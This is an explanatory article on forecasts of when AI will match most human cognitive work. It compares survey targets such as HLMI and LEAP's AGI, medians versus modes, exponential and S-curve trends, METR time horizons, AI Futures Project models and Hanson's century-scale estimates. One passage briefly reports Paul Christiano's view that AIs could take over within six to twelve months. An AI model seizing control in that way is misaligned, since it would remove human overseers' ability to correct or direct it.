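# How long until AI matches most human cognitive work: judging a 100-year estimate against exponential and S-curve trends

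## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long artificial intelligence will take to reach some milestone. The most debated milestone is human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract or debugging a program. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have all predicted when it will arrive. Some people expect it within two years, many around the middle of the century, and a few in a hundred years or more.

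Much of this disagreement concerns the technology. AI might keep improving exponentially, by a constant percentage in each period, or it might follow an S-curve, which starts out nearly the same way and then levels off. But some of it arises because people are answering different questions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, ranging from the first system with some particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. Even forecasters who care only about what machines can do use several definitions, which would be met at different times.

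### The targets

The most quoted forecasts come from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023, and the results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives once machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. That standard is severe because it covers plumbing as well as tax law and excludes machines that do the work better but cost more than people. The researchers were to ignore tasks that require being human, such as sitting on a jury. They were also to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so HLMI could arrive while nearly everyone still has a job.

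A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour, defined as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The same exception for jurors and instruction about feasibility applied.

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 but full automation of labour a 50% chance only by 2116, even though the two events sound almost identical. A job is a bundle of tasks, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not peculiar to one sample.

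Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and tried to name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured robots for one question and software for the other, or estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

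The term HLMI has also had different meanings. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) uses it for machines that can do human professions "at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than beating every worker at every task. HLMI dates from different surveys therefore can't be compared without checking how each survey defines the term.

A newer target leaves the plumbing out. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. The panel's name is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, and its target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must be a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

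- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

An unreleased system in a laboratory would not qualify, however capable it was. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that the event has happened, rather than forecasting the event directly. The institute's wording is also inconsistent, because a footnote to the same post describes a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

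The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deliberately uses those top performers as its standard. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this with a thought experiment. If TED-AI were introduced today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It would not have to do all these jobs at once, but it would have to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI more simply, as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The update gives a separate date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it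 alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Suppose a company releases a system that has no body but matches the best human experts at virtually all desk work. An hour of its work costs three times as much as an hour of a person's.

| Target | Reached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | Yes | It beats 90th-percentile professionals at desk work, at under five times their cost |
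| TED-AI | Yes, if there is enough computing power | It matches top experts, and it need not be cheaper than they are |
| HLMI | No | It costs more than human workers and cannot wire a house |
| Full automation of labour | No | Electricians and surgeons remain, and so does the cost problem |

Suppose the system appears in 2032, its price drops below human wages in 2036, and robots master the last manual trade in 2065. Two forecasters who foresee this same history could both correctly give dates 33 years apart, if one is forecasting the system's arrival and the other the automation of the last manual trade. The survey answers hint at a lag of this kind. Researchers expected most of the 39 tasks in the survey to become feasible within ten years, but expected wiring a new home to take 17.

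The targets can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. The forecasting site Metaculus has a definition of AGI that includes robotics, so an AI with expert-level cognitive skills but no body would fail it. But 80,000 Hours notes that another system could meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### What "100 years" can mean

Even if everyone agrees on the target, a forecast of 100 years could be the median, mean or mode of a range of possible dates. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. The mode is the single most likely date.

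Here is an invented forecaster's full opinion:

| Wait | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 years | 16% | 16% |
| 20 to 50 years | 16% | 32% |
| 50 to 100 years | 18% | 50% |
| 100 to 200 years | 20% | 70% |
| 200 to 500 years | 20% | 90% |
| 500 to 1,500 years | 10% | 100% |

The running total of probability reaches 50% at 100 years, so that is the median. The mean, taking the middle of each band, is about 221 years, and nearly half of it comes from the last 10% of the probability. The mode is somewhere in the next 20 years, because the first band has 0.8% per year and every later band has less. The same person could truthfully report any of these three figures as the forecast for human-level AI, and the chance of arrival within 20 years would still be 16%.

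Converting a bare "100 years" into a chance within 20 years requires guessing how the probability is spread over time. If the chance is the same every year and 100 years is the mean, that chance is 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years. If 100 years is the median, the yearly chance is about 0.7% and the 20-year chance is 13%. For 100 years to be the most likely date, the probability has to be concentrated around it. A bell curve that puts two-thirds of the probability between 60 and 140 years gives only about a 2% chance within 20 years. The median of that curve is also 100 years, so two forecasters can share a median and still differ sixfold or more on the chance within 20 years.

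"Not in my lifetime" is even vaguer. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 45 years may mean only that AI probably won't match most human cognitive work in that time. If the chance is the same every year, that allows up to a 26% chance of it happening within 20 years. If the speaker means that it would be astonishing, say a 5% chance over 45 years, the 20-year figure drops to about 2%.

The surveys' century-long forecasts cover a wide range of dates, so anyone who cites them as evidence that AI is a century off is also citing a one-in-ten chance that it comes quite soon. The 2023 forecast for full automation of labour had a median 93 years away but gave a 10% chance by 2037, only 14 years after the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey's median was 122 years away, with a 10% chance within 20 years.

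That one in ten is an average across people who disagree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw 2023 answers. Among respondents who gave a probability of full automation within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 2%, because most thought it very unlikely and a minority gave it a serious chance. Other respondents gave the number of years until they would put the probability at 50%. Their median answer was 70 years, but their mean was 784,000 years, evidently because somebody entered a very large number. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities for each year instead of averaging the years. Adamczewski prefers reporting two dates instead of one, and suggests the years by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%.

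Confusing a mode with a median has already produced misleading headlines. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the group's most likely year, and their medians were later. Alexander's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* warned at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. When the group released a new model, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a figure from the new model's median settings and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project explained the mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group's medians had also moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

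Modes and medians differ like this because forecasts of AI tend to have a long tail on the late side. In *AI Futures Model*, Eli Lifland, one of the group's members, gave a 10% chance of an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His 90% date is more than fifty years after his median, while his 10% date is five years before it.

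A median forecast can also be conditional. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and S-curves

Some forecasters prefer to extend a measured trend rather than poll opinions. Something that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time, however large it already is. For example, money at 7% interest doubles in about ten years, whether it is a hundred pounds or a million.

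The AI trend that forecasters extend most often is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR updated the series in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6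 months.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of a little over three in a year. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of ten. Going from a working week to a working year takes between five and six doublings, or more than three years at the slower pace and about 20 months at the faster one.

None of the targets is a time horizon, however, and nobody knows what horizon would amount to human-level AI. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, or about ten doublings, so going from one to the other would take about three years at the faster pace and six at the slower, provided the doubling continues.

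Charts of such trends usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes are evenly spaced. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The choice of scale can greatly change a forecast. Say an AI's horizon has grown from one minute to 100 minutes in six years, and the goal is 10,000 minutes. On an ordinary scale it has come 1% of the way, and extending its progress in a straight line gives another 600 years. On a logarithmic scale it is halfway there, and a straight line gives another six years.

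Neither calculation would hold if growth followed an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then slows and flattens out at a ceiling. The share of households with a telephone, for example, had to level off because it could not rise above 100%. In the standard version, the logistic curve, growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, the curve starts as a nearly straight line and gradually becomes horizontal.

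If AI progress follows an S-curve, the date it reaches human level depends on where the curve levels off. If that is well above human level, AI reaches human level on the steep part of the curve, at nearly the same date an exponential would give, so an S-curve does not by itself imply a long wait. If the curve levels off below human level, AI won't get there until somebody invents a different technology with a higher limit.

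## How far apart are the forecasts, and why?

As of December 2026, the earliest serious forecasts of human-level AI fall within the next thirteen months, and the latest fall in the next century. At the early end, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast on 10 November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

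A week later, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans, by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

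In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this forecast and gives reasons to doubt it.

On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the dates are a few years later. The median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. A newer Metaculus reading, from some time after mid-May, has a median of 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people have contributed.

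LEAP's panellists, whom the Forecasting Research Institute questioned between 20 April and 11 May 2026, expect a much longer wait. Allowing for the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century, the experts' forecast gives it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If AGI does arrive this century, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The AI Futures Project gives AI that matches top experts roughly even odds by the end of 2027, while LEAP's experts give a less demanding kind of AI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and its definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, but neither difference comes close to explaining the gap.

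The AI Impacts survey, with medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, is now dated. The researchers who answered it in autumn 2023 typically gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. In a newer survey of AI researchers, which made the news on 7 November 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That preference can't be converted into an arrival date.

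The sceptics doubt different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues only against 2027, and mostly against how the AI Futures Project arrived at that date. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that the wait will last several decades, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The economist Robin Hanson estimates a century or more.

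| Forecast | When made | Who | Target | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Members of the AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | After mid-May 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers | AGI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists | AGI, desk work only | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
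| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | AGI, desk work only | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Published AI researchers | HLMI | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | A smaller group from the same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

### Different targets

The last two rows show how much the choice of target can matter. Both forecasts come from one survey of one profession, yet they are 69 years apart, three times the gap between 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050. AI Impacts has offered explanations, and 80,000 Hours adds a guess that respondents may have imagined a world in which machines beat people at every task but people still hold a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Or they may not have thought hard about the questions.

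Small changes to a definition also matter. The AI Futures Project invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025 and asked them about HLMI, which it defined as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. The median answer was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts figure for HLMI, but the AI Impacts definition also requires machines to do physical work and to be cheaper than people. The two groups surveyed were different too, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

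Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members had not agreed on whether to make this assumption, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, have to allow for the possibility of a war over Taiwan or a treaty that pauses AI development. Two people could therefore agree completely about the technology and still give different dates.

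### Question wording

Experts can give very different answers to logically the same question when it is asked in different ways. In the AI Impacts survey, some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years. The two groups should have agreed on average, since both kinds of answer describe the same opinion, but their forecasts differed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its forecasting model, takes the size of the difference as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

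One of LEAP's questions also had a wording problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute then presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to choose rapid progress, would answer 23% for rapid progress despite believing it has no chance of happening.

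The AGI question in the table mostly avoids this problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But people are also bad at expressing small probabilities. The same critique cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other risks to guide them, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Nobody has shown an effect of that size for AGI dates, but a forecaster who says "5% by 2033" may not be clearly distinguishing 5% from 1% or 0.1%.

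### Who answers

Each group of forecasters has its own weakness. The heads of AI companies see new systems first, but they have products to sell, and people who doubted that AGI was near would have been less likely to start such companies. Published researchers know the technology, but a researcher can excel at one type of algorithm without learning to forecast the whole field. 80,000 Hours suspects that the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on near-term political and economic events, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

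Two teams of superforecasters with excellent records used the same Metaculus definition of AGI but gave similar probabilities for dates 18 years apart. In 2022, a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with a long-standing interest in AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. Timing explains part of the gap, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's own dates had moved earlier since 2022. The rest probably reflects who joins a team like Samotsvety, but people interested in AI also tend to know more about it, and we can't tell from this comparison whether interest or knowledge shortened the forecast.

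LEAP's results suggest that expertise affects forecasts less than one would expect. Its AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for AGI were within three years of each other. For a nearer milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, the superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the general public's was 2037.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

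Much of the remaining disagreement is about feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If they make research faster, better systems arrive sooner and make research faster again. If human-level AI were ten years away at the old pace, a constant 1.7-fold speed-up would cut the wait to about six years, and a speed-up that kept growing would cut it further. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Impacts respondents thought an intelligence explosion was about 50% likely once machines could do every task.

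The AI Futures Project's method centres on this feedback and turns trends into dates in three stages. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. To estimate when it would arrive, the group originally extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed how long a horizon such an AI would need. It then adjusted the trend for a possible slowdown in the growth of money, chips and staff, which would slow progress, and for AI's help with research, which would speed it up. It also allowed for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, since an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

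The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Once coding is automated, a laboratory still has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill the group calls research taste. The model estimates how quickly AI acquires this skill and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress in the meantime.

In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress may accelerate or slow down. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. If AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If not, progress slows until more computing power arrives. TED-AI belongs to this stage. Across many runs of the model with different settings, the outcomes range from superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher to no intelligence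 explosion.

Some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses that strongly affect the forecasts. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median forecasts for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The new modelling changed the group's forecasts more than all the new evidence since April 2025 did.

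#### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were unhappy with having to guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need, so they added two other measures, AI company revenue and coding uplift. They prefer coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1.

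Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. After allowing for feedback and other evidence, Kokotajlo arrived at a final median of November 2027.

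Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 is far from certain. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the forecast date by only about a year, whereas raising the doubling time from five months to ten would delay it by 21 months. If the trend did not continue, the calculation would be of very little use.

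All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

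#### The November forecast

Using METR's report, Lifland and colleagues then worked out that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The group kept only the model runs that produced this speedup, and in the median one the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods.

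| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027; later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each gain in AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
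| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. It comes from a small set of model runs that the authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier, and a model that has just failed a test so badly may be wrong in other ways. The authors acknowledge this and list possible reasons for the failure without settling on one. The simpler methods don't depend on those runs, and most are conservative in one respect because they leave out any further speed-up from automation. But they too rely heavily on information from a single company.

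#### Objections to the method

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later changed position. One of the resulting objections concerns the step from the Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at law or management, where it may need data that a laboratory can't generate. People who expect a long wait usually expect it at this step, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. The AI Futures Project itself describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. This objection matters most for human-level AI, because it would stand even if every date in the table above were right.

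Another objection is that extra computing power may also have sped up Anthropic's progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, giving them more computers for experiments becomes more worthwhile, so Anthropic has probably done that. A model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its trend, would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even with no change in the help from AI. Tadepalli thinks the extra computing power explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. The speed-up would be just as real, but less of it would come from AI helping to improve AI, and a company can't keep buying computers ever faster.

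Tadepalli also distrusts the reports of uplift. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to twelve times as fast. Even a factor of seven would have strange consequences. On Greenblatt's model, it would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this amounts to an uplift of about 1.3, far below seven. AI's total uplift is probably higher than 1.3, as Tadepalli also expects, because GPT-5.2 was already useful.

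Finally, Tadepalli had dismissed Google DeepMind as a contender, thinking that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to stay ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models caught up on public benchmarks. If AI's help with research were already deciding which company leads, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

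### Trends against history

Even people who accept the same measurements disagree about how far to extend them. The AI Futures Project believes that forecasts from quantitative trends have done better than intuition alone. Its favourite examples are early writers who compared computers with the brain. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s, which looked eccentric then but much less so now. Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 and predicted it for 2010, so the method doesn't guarantee a good answer.

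Revenue is the clearest example of why a forecaster might trust the historical record over an extrapolation. When the AI Futures Project wrote up its model in December 2025, the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Every fast-growing technology industry so far has levelled off long before that point. A forecaster who gives most weight to this record will treat the current exponential as the early part of an S-curve. The AI Futures Project agrees that there is "something silly" about the extrapolation, but gives it some weight because it thinks AI could in principle do every kind of work and so might be the exception.

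The same disagreement exists inside the group. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead shared a model and most of their evidence, and still published quite different forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
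| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ by forty years on the latest. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for a shortage of training data and for unnoticed mistakes, after the dates from the group's previous model turned out too early. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its 90% chance of an Automated Coder by 2035 to 80%. These are judgements about how often careful forecasting models are wrong, which no new benchmark result would settle.

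Near-term predictions don't separate the two camps either. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally good at forecasting AI progress in 2025. Lifland and Erdil can expect similar benchmark scores next year and still make long-term forecasts that differ by decades, because they disagree about what those scores will lead to.

### How the medians have moved

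In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. By early 2025 it had fallen to April 2030, according to an old reading of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It had risen to 2033 by February 2026, but was back down to November 2030 in a later reading. Metaculus also has a question about "weak" AGI, a single system that can, among other things, do school-level mathematics and explore a difficult video game. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecast for weak AGI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027.

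Published researchers also shortened their forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, little more than a year apart, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came forward by 13 years and the median for full automation of labour by 48, from 2164 to 2116.

The AI Futures Project's members moved their forecasts later during 2025, then began moving them earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because new data showed time horizons doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months,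 that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

Other forecasters revised their estimates in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts using roughly similar definitions. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

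Forecasts should change with new evidence, but forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Anyone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it today, so revisions to good forecasts should be about equally likely to go in either direction. The long shift toward earlier dates on Metaculus between 2020 and 2025 suggests that forecasters kept reacting too little to new evidence, although a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern. The reversals since then are closer to what good forecasts would show. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most groups still underestimated AI progress over the last 18 months.

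The revisions are also large relative to the time remaining. When the median is four years away, a three-year swing on Metaculus is most of the wait, though it would hardly matter for an event 50 years off. Forecasters also tend to move together because they read the same reports and try the same models, so a dozen people bringing their dates forward in one month may reflect little more than one piece of news.

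LEAP's panel has been much steadier. The institute asked panellists twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This could reflect good judgement or slowness to react. Panellists also forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026, with medians between three and four hours. METR measured one model's time horizon at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

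## How does anyone arrive at 100 years?

Two methods lead to estimates of a century or more. In a fractional-progress estimate, forecasters ask experts how much of the distance to human level their field has covered, then assume that the rest will go at the same pace. The best-known advocate of this method is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. With an elapsed-time prior, forecasters ignore what AI can do and base a probability only on how long people have tried to build human-level AI without succeeding.

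### Hanson's survey

In 2012 Hanson attended a conference on probability in AI, the area he had once worked in, and reviewed its progress over the previous two decades. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges thought about 27% of its sentences were true and 8% picked out an important event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem, but he guessed that in those twenty years the field had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

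Hanson kept asking the question at workshops, conferences and private events until 2017, and collected answers from 14 named people. He wanted them to judge each subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't look back and define the field as whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers, some of which appear below. The last column extends each expert's pace in a straight line.

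| Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Passed human level over 20 years ago | No answer | 0 |
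| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Natural language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

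Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a school timetable without clashes. In the 1990s, computers were already better at this than people.

The median answer in the full list is 5% in 20 years, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. At that rate, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. If the field had covered 10% in those 20 years, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. Counting from 2012, human-level AI would arrive in 2392 at the slower rate or 2192 at the faster one. Hanson concluded, more cautiously, that there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

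When simply asked for a date, AI researchers gave much shorter forecasts than Hanson. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts, contrasts their 50 years with his century or more. In the transcript, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he prefers his own method because researchers contradict themselves when the question changes, putting the loss of most jobs much later than the point when computers can do nearly everything. This inconsistency persisted in the 2023 survey, where the median forecast for full automation of labour was 2116.

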